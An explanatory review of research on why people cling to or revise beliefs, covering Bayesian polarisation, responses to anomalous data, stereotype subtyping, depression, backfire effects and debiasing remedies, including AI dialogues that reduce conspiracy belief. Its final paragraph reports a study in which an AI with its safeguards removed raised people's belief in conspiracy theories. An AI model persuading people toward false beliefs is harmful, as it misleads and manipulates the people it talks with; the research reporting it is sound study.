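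This reader will rate the study whose finding they agree with as better, even if both used equally good methods, and they make no mistake in doing so. The ratings in Lord and colleagues' study followed much the same pattern. But rating studies this way doesn't produce polarisation. With τ at 0.5, the unfavourable finding has a probability of 0.35 if the death penalty deters crime and 0.65 if it doesn't, and these figures are reversed for the favourable finding. The two likelihood ratios cancel out, so the reader is still 90% sure.

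The reader goes wrong if they first use their belief to mark down the unfavourable study, and then update as though the 60% and 34% were independent facts about the two studies. That would make them about 93% sure, while an opponent who began at 10% would fall to about 7%. They would be using the same expectation twice, like the observer who sees a ball as red because they expected red. (The observers in Rabin and Schrag's model go further and mistake contrary evidence for support.)

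Polarisation can still be reasonable if people disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, as the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in 2014. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a job applicant, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the applicant is good. They read a glowing reference from the applicant's present employer. An honest employer praises 80% of good workers and 20% of bad ones. A scheming employer wants to keep good workers and get rid of bad ones, so he praises 20% of good workers and 80% of bad ones.

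Ann is 80% sure that this employer is honest, while Ben is 80% sure that they are scheming. For Ann, the chance of such a reference is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% if the applicant is good

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% if the applicant is bad

Ann therefore becomes 68% sure that the applicant is good, while Ben, for whom the two figures are swapped, becomes only 32% sure. They began with the same opinion of the applicant, read the same letter and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they now disagree. Similarly, two readers of research on capital punishment might disagree about which methods to trust or about the researchers' motives.

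This argument works much less well for the firefighter experiments. Ann and Ben reach different conclusions because they started with different views of the employer. The experimenters assigned students at random to read one version or the other, so the two groups should have had similar views at the start about firefighting, experimenters and everything else. By the end, both groups knew that their cases were fictitious. The students had reason to doubt the debriefing, since the experimenters had already deceived them, but they said that they believed it.

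It also doesn't easily explain why Hey and colleagues' participants ignored what they learned late about a source's credibility. They evidently thought credibility mattered, since those who knew about it beforehand used it. A Bayesian who learned later that an accuser was unreliable would go back and give the accusation less weight.

Noor and Yang also warn against defending every odd response in this way. If a theorist can choose whatever hidden doubts make a person's answer correct, almost any answer will look rational. The defence is more convincing when researchers ask people how much they trust a source before showing them what it says, and then check whether that trust predicts how much their opinions change.

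## When and how people revise a faulty schema

Suppose someone thinks that bright plastic restaurants serve bad food, and then has an excellent meal in one. They could change their mind, but they have other options. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) lists seven ways of responding to evidence that a theory can't explain.

| Response | What the diner might do |
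|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Forget the meal without trying to explain it |
| Reject it | Decide they were so hungry that anything would have tasted good |
| Exclude it from the theory | Decide that the belief was only ever about burgers, and this was a curry |
| Hold it in abeyance | Admit that they can't explain the meal yet, but expect to do so one day |
| Reinterpret it | Accept that the meal was excellent, but credit a visiting chef |
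| Change a minor part of the theory | Add that family-run plastic restaurants are an exception |
| Change the theory | Stop judging food by the furniture |

Only the last of the seven responses changes the central belief. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) found general support for the list but added an eighth response, remaining unsure whether the evidence is valid.

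Classroom examples show how easily people dismiss evidence against a schema. One ninth-grader believed that mustard causes colds and that Mars Bars don't. She then saw identical evidence about each, which showed no connection between either food and colds. She concluded correctly that the Mars Bars didn't matter, but for mustard she pointed to two cases with a cold and ignored the two without one. In another class, students who thought a light bulb uses up electric current saw meters show the same current on both sides of it, and some said that "the apparatus is bust".

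People can also accept the evidence and protect the belief by changing something less important. Before a three-week course on evolution, 1% of the students in one study agreed that fossils were put on Earth to confuse humans, and afterwards 7% did. More than half of these students were creationists, and Chinn and Brewer think that some of them adopted the idea to explain the fossils they had just learned about.

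Rejecting surprising evidence is often sensible. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. Among undergraduates whose chemistry experiment gave a correct result that contradicted their beliefs, 45% decided the result was wrong. This was a reasonable suspicion, since students do make mistakes in the laboratory, but nearly half of those who blamed an error couldn't say what it was.

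### Sixty-four students and a meteor

In *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) tested what makes people accept contrary evidence. They had 64 undergraduates read an argument that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Some also read about a rival theory that volcanoes caused it. Everyone then read evidence against the meteor theory, for example that a clay layer had taken 10,000 years to form, when the theory implied months or years.

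Chinn and Brewer counted a student as accepting the evidence if they thought it was both valid and inconsistent with the meteor theory. Only four of the 32 students who firmly believed the meteor theory accepted the evidence, compared with six of the ten who preferred the volcano theory. These students had little personal stake in the question, and most had probably formed their opinion a few minutes earlier. But the ten had also just read a long argument for the meteor theory without being persuaded, so they may have differed from the others in more than their choice of theory.

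Better evidence didn't help much. Some students read a version with two independent methods and scientists from all over the world, designed to answer every objection people had raised in earlier trials. On average, they found it no more believable than other students found the result of a single study. Of the 16 who rejected it, seven did so by criticising one method and ignoring the other.

Reading about the volcano theory also didn't make students more willing to give up the meteor theory. This was surprising, because having an alternative seems to matter in other cases. Chinn and Brewer describe research on adolescents who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces. Some worked out from experiments that volume determines it. Many others kept their old theory despite the same experiments, but changed it once they were told the right principle. Perhaps people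 need an alternative only when they need some theory, and few undergraduates need a theory about the Cretaceous. The adolescents also learned that the new principle was correct, whereas the undergraduates learned only that a rival theory existed.

People may revise a faulty schema more readily when the evidence leaves less to interpret. Students who watched a colourless liquid boil away resisted the idea that its mass stayed the same. Those who instead watched iodine turn into a coloured gas, which they could see filling the flask, accepted the idea.

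### Exceptions to a stereotype

The diner who makes an exception of family-run restaurants is subtyping, which means putting contrary cases in a separate category so that the belief about the rest can stay the same. Lewis Bott and Gregory Murphy, in *Subtyping as a knowledge preservation strategy in category learning*, give the example of someone who thinks British people are snobbish, meets one who isn't, and reasons that she has to be friendly because she is a travel agent. They add that subtyping isn't always a mistake. Turkeys don't fly, but they are unusually large, so it makes sense to treat them separately and go on believing that birds fly.

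Weber and Crocker (1983) tested three ideas about how stereotypes change. In bookkeeping, each contrary case adjusts the stereotype a little. In conversion, a few dramatic cases overturn it. In subtyping, people set dramatic cases aside. The researchers gave people descriptions of lawyers containing a fixed amount of information that contradicted the stereotype. In one version, a few lawyers had nearly all the contrary traits, and in the other, many lawyers had one or two each.

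The stereotype stayed stronger when the contrary traits were concentrated in a few lawyers than when they were spread out, as subtyping predicts. People seemed to see these few lawyers as unrepresentative of lawyers in general. Conversion predicts that the few extreme lawyers would change the stereotype more, and bookkeeping predicts that the arrangement wouldn't matter. When the traits were spread out, however, people adjusted the stereotype roughly as bookkeeping predicts, perhaps because no lawyer was different enough to set aside.

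Several later experiments found the same thing, but the rule has exceptions. Gurwitz and Dodge (1977) had 130 students read about three friends of a woman from a stereotyped group. Contrary evidence weakened the students' stereotyped impression of the woman more when it was all about one friend. But they were judging one woman, whereas Weber and Crocker's participants were judging a whole profession. *Cognitive models of stereotype change* also reports some support for conversion when people believed that a group's members were much alike. If all members are alike, a single dramatic exception is strong evidence about the rest.

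Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, argue that subtyping could come from ordinary, careful categorisation. Suppose someone has met 20 lawyers who fit a stereotype and ten who don't, and estimates the share who fit by the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind. If they treat all 30 as one group, the estimate is:

(20 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 65.6%

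If they divide the lawyers into two groups, they estimate the share in each group and weight it by the group's size:

20/30 × (20 + 1)/(20 + 2) + 10/30 × (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 66.4%

The second estimate is higher, even though no one has ignored any evidence, because the imaginary cases have more influence on the smaller group. But the difference is only 0.8 percentage points, and it would shrink to 0.1 with ten times as many lawyers. On this account, enough contrary cases should overcome subtyping.

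Spicer and Sanborn tested this by showing 116 students up to 90 lawyers, with twice as many contrary traits as all other traits combined. Students again thought that contrary traits were more common when they were spread out. This difference seemed to shrink during the experiment, as predicted, but the change was not quite statistically significant.

The careful-categorisation model fitted the results best, but it barely beat a model that puts all lawyers in a single group. Its best-fitting version put every lawyer in a separate group, so it predicted no difference between the two arrangements. The experiment is therefore better evidence that subtyping happens than that subtyping is rational.

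### Repairing a ship at sea

Replacing a causal model is harder than adjusting a percentage because the number of possible models grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables can form 25 causal diagrams without loops, four can form 543 and five can form 29,281. Nobody can keep them all in mind and update the probability of each one. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, propose that people keep one diagram and change it a little at a time, by adding, removing or reversing an arrow. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others.

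A person who works this way can end up with a fairly accurate model, but the result depends on where they start. The firm that advertises only in the high season has a diagram with one arrow, from advertising to sales. Removing that arrow would leave the rise in sales unexplained, and adding one from the season to sales would explain nothing more. Neither change improves the diagram on its own, so the firm has no reason to make either, though it needs both. A firm that had started by crediting the season would have equally little reason to credit advertising.

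Someone who compared all the diagrams would see that the sales figures aren't enough to distinguish these two, and would stay unsure, whereas each firm would be confident. In Bramley and colleagues' model, the changes are partly random, so a person may occasionally find a better diagram even when the first step towards it brings no improvement.

This fits earlier experiments in which people repeatedly drew a diagram of a system of causes while testing it. Their drawings were "sticky", tending to stay the same or similar even after the evidence favoured a different diagram. When people did redraw, they fitted the new diagram to the latest tests and neglected the earlier ones. A person can therefore cling to an old belief and overweight recent evidence in the same task.

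Across three experiments, the Neurath's ship model best accounted for people's answers overall, but people differed a lot. Some seemed to use a simpler rule of switching one thing on and drawing an arrow from it to whatever else came on. If A switches on B and B switches on C, this rule adds a false direct arrow from A to C.

### When the evidence becomes inexplicable

Sometimes people replace the whole ship. In Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, the trigger is an observation that none of a person's current models allows. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of a model M after an observation o as:

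P(M | o) = P(M) × P(o | M) / Σ P(M′) × P(o | M′)

The sum covers every model the person considers possible. If every model assigns the observation zero probability, the sum is zero and the rule gives no result. Halpern and colleagues assume the person then switches to a second set of beliefs, which the person need not have been aware of before.

One example is a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a governor in British India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expected people to hunt cobras, but people also bred them for the money, and many of the snakes escaped. In the model, each level of the snake population subtracts 2 points and the bounty subtracts 1.

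| | Snake population | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | 2 |
| Bounty, as the governor expected | 0 | 1 |
| Bounty, as it turned out | 2 | 5 |

The governor's model can't explain a rise in the number of snakes, so the governor abandons the model and withdraws the bounty. By contrast, an imaginary tribe is caught in another learning trap. Its members pray every morning because they believe the sun won't rise otherwise. If they missed a morning, the sunrise would refute the belief. But their belief makes them afraid to miss one, so each sunrise confirms what they expected.

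In a third example, someone is sure that one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both levers actually pay out half the time. If the person keeps pulling the left lever, they will conclude that the right one is better and switch. The same thing will then happen with the right lever, so they will waver endlessly. Wins and losses are possible under both hypotheses, so no single result can force the person to abandon both.

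That seriously limits how far the theory applies to people. Most real beliefs allow for chance, so hardly anything is strictly impossible under them. The observer of the urns could have drawn 1,000 blue balls in a row from an urn that is 70% red. People presumably give up a model when the evidence becomes too improbable, but the theory gives no threshold for this. It also treats observations as facts, while a real governor might have rejected the snake count or blamed the weather. And the governor turns to the correct model only because Halpern and colleagues supplied it, which leaves open where people get a better model.

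A person can also suspect that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Halpern and colleagues give such a person an estimate, ξ, of the chance that an action will produce a surprise, and a value, v*, for what they would learn from it:

value of the action = ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × its usual value

If an action usually worth 5 has a 10% chance of a surprise worth 20, its expected value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. The person will choose it over a familiar action worth 6 but not over one worth 8, so people who are doing well have little reason to test their beliefs. Simply telling Esponda and colleagues' students that their answer was wrong may have helped them so much because it gave them a reason to expect surprises.

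### Good news in depression

Many people with depression expect to fail, and success doesn't always change this. In *Why dysfunctional expectations in depression persist*, Kube, Rief and colleagues (2018) gave a performance test to 58 people with major depression and 59 healthy people. Among those who were told they had done better than they expected, the healthy people raised their expectations, but the people with depression did not. When the feedback confirmed their expectations, the two groups responded alike.

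Kube, Rief and Glombiewski (2017) suggested in *On the Maintenance of Expectations in Major Depression* that people keep such expectations by explaining the good news away, which they call cognitive immunisation. Someone might treat a success as an exception ("it was an easy task"), or doubt that good news is genuine, for example by assuming that a person who helped them had another motive. Chinn and Brewer's students explained away evidence about clay and light bulbs in much the same way.

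To test this explanation, Kube and colleagues changed how 59 people with raised levels of depression thought about unexpectedly good feedback, and this affected how much their expectations changed. Later tests have mostly not found this effect. *On the revision of negative expectations in people with depressive symptoms*, a report on a project funded by the DFG, Germany's national research foundation, describes an experiment with 139 patients. Some were encouraged to discount good feedback and others to take it seriously, but their expectations did not change by significantly different amounts. A second experiment, in which 156 patients learned about other patients' good experiences of therapy, also found no significant overall difference. *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* reports three more experiments, on people who were not patients, with the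 same outcome.

The evidence that people with depressive symptoms fail to learn from good news is stronger than the evidence for why they do. According to *Are depressive symptoms linked to a reduced pupillary response*, the difficulty seems limited to good news, since these people respond to bad news much as others do. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* also linked depression to a weaker response to good news about the risk of unpleasant events, and poor memory for the figures did not explain the link.

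It is harder to say who is making the mistake. Psychologists have often found that healthy people respond more to good news than to bad, which is also a bias. An expectation based on years of failure should also change less after one good result. But if those failures came partly from depression, they may not represent what the person can do when well.

The type of depression may matter too. In the second experiment, patients with episodic depression became considerably more hopeful about therapy after learning from reports how it had helped others, while those with persistent depression changed less. The persistent group changed least of all when the researchers encouraged them to discount the reports.

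### Old ideas beneath new ones

Even after people change their minds, the old idea may remain, as it seems to in the astronomers who hesitate over statements about orbits. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked adults with many years of science education to judge as fast as they could whether statements were true. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", were true on both the scientific and the intuitive view. Others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", used the same ideas but were true only on the scientific view. Likewise, some false statements were false on both views and others only on the scientific view. In all ten topics tested, from astronomy to germs and fractions, people were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed.

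Nearly every adult has heard that the Earth goes round the sun, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain a delay in cases like that one. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning a scientific theory suppresses the earlier one without erasing it. But seeing the sun cross the sky every day might be enough to slow people down, so the delay doesn't prove that they have kept a whole intuitive theory.

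A similar thing happens on a much smaller scale when a story changes. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* (Schüler, Blinova and Frick, 2026) gives the example of Terry, who decides to buy an oboe but changes her mind and buys a cello. Readers take longer to read a later sentence about her cello than they would if she had wanted a cello all along, though many can still say correctly which instrument she bought. Old information can therefore continue to come to mind even after people have updated their beliefs.

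Richter, Bays and colleagues (2019) found in *Flexible updating of dynamic knowledge structures* that the best-learned schemas were not the hardest to change. They taught 64 people where pictures belonged on an invisible circle. Most pictures of animals, for example, appeared in the same quarter. Then, without warning, they moved one category to a different quarter. Half of the participants met the change on the first day, and the rest a day later, after their memory of the original pattern had had time to settle.

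Two days after the change, the people who had encountered it on the first day were more likely to put the moved pictures back in the old quarter. Their errors leaned towards the old pattern, so they hadn't simply forgotten more. Richter and colleagues suggest that people notice a change better when they have a firm idea of what to expect. But these participants had also learned both patterns on one day, which may have made the two harder to tell apart. People also give up a day-old belief about pictures much more easily than a lifelong one about motion.

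### Whether corrections backfire

Chinn and Brewer found that one student rated the meteor theory higher after reading evidence against it. The student wrote, "This further proves the meteor impact theory." If people often responded this way, correcting them would be a bad idea, and Nyhan and Reifler's 2010 work led many people to think that this was a common response to political corrections.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, expanded the project that had found a backfire effect on only one of 36 issues to cover 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. No correction reliably moved people away from the facts. Together with Guess and Coppock's experiments, this is strong evidence against a general backfire effect, though it doesn't rule out that an occasional person reacts like Chinn and Brewer's student.

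Some apparent backfires are probably measurement errors. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by half a point, but chance variation in how people answer has a standard deviation of 1 point. About 31% of people will then seem to believe the claim more strongly than before. If better questions cut the variation to 0.3 points, the figure falls to about 5%, even though the correction has the same effect. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) found in real data that backfires were more common for claims they had measured less reliably.

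Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that the backfire effect doesn't explain why political misperceptions last. Corrections usually work at first, but their effects often fade, and people keep hearing the false claims from politicians and media they trust. How long a remedy lasts therefore matters as much as its initial effect.

### Comparing the remedies

People seldom look for alternative explanations unprompted. *Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) describes how people often test one possibility at a time and stop when it seems good enough. Someone who asks whether the manager is to blame for a shop's losses may look only at the manager's decisions and never ask whether demand has fallen. The evidence may fit falling demand as well as it fits the manager being to blame, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Writers have advised people to consider the opposite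 since at least Francis Bacon, apparently with little effect.

A specific instruction at the right moment works better. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) repeated the experiment with two conflicting studies of the death penalty. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but the bias disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. The question addresses people's specific error, which is to treat a flaw in a study's method as more serious when they dislike the result.

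In *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, Anderson tried a similar approach on the firefighter problem. Some people thought of reasons for both possible relationships before they saw the cases, and others explained the opposite relationship afterwards. Both exercises reduced perseverance. This fits the idea that the belief had persisted because people had considered reasons for only one side. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) later found that explaining any plausible alternative outcome also helps, even if it isn't the exact opposite.

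But asking for too many reasons can do harm. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to think of either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely, while those asked for two did not. The difficulty of finding ten seems to have misled them, just as the difficulty of recalling 12 examples of their own assertiveness misled the people asked to do that.

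When a claim about an event is retracted, people need something to put in its place. Schüler and colleagues review experiments in which Kendeou and colleagues added reasons for a change such as Terry's. One sentence of explanation stopped readers slowing down, but a more sensitive test showed that the old information still came to mind. Three sentences of explanation removed that effect too. Pictures didn't help in Schüler and colleagues' own two experiments, with 322 and 357 people. In the second, the texts also explained the change, but the old information still came to mind, so an explanation doesn't always suppress it.

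Teachers can apply the same principle with a refutation text, which states a misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera (2022) combined 44 comparisons and found that students learned about 0.4 standard deviations more from such texts than from other materials.

The most detailed remedy is to rebut a person's own reasons for a belief. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI system, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued with some of them about that evidence over three rounds and, for comparison, chatted with the rest about something else.

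| Remedy | Effect | Last measured |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the opposite relationship | Less perseverance | Same session |
| Asking how one would judge the opposite result | Little or no remaining bias | Same session |
| Three sentences explaining a change in a story | Old information no longer detectable | Same session |
| Fact-checks in four countries (Porter and Wood, 2021) | False belief down by at least 0.59 on a five-point scale | More than two weeks later |
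| Rebuttal of a person's own reasons | Belief in the conspiracy theory down by about 20% | Two months later |

The effects are on different scales and concern very different beliefs, so the table can't show which remedy is strongest. It is easier to change someone's view of an imaginary firefighter than of a conspiracy they have believed for years. The durations are more informative. Costello and colleagues found no sign that their effect had faded after two months, which is unusual, although most participants still believed the conspiracy theory to some degree. The effects of considering the opposite may also last for months, but the experiments on it did not test that.

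Their result also seems to depend on the evidence in the replies. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers found that the conversations stopped working when they told the AI to persuade people without using facts. Conspiracy believers often know many details that a general correction doesn't address. A tailored reply addresses more of them, which leaves believers with fewer reasons to reject the rest of the reply.

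Arguments can persuade people to adopt false beliefs as well as abandon them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had removed the AI's safeguards, and it was about as effective at raising people's belief in the theory as at lowering it.
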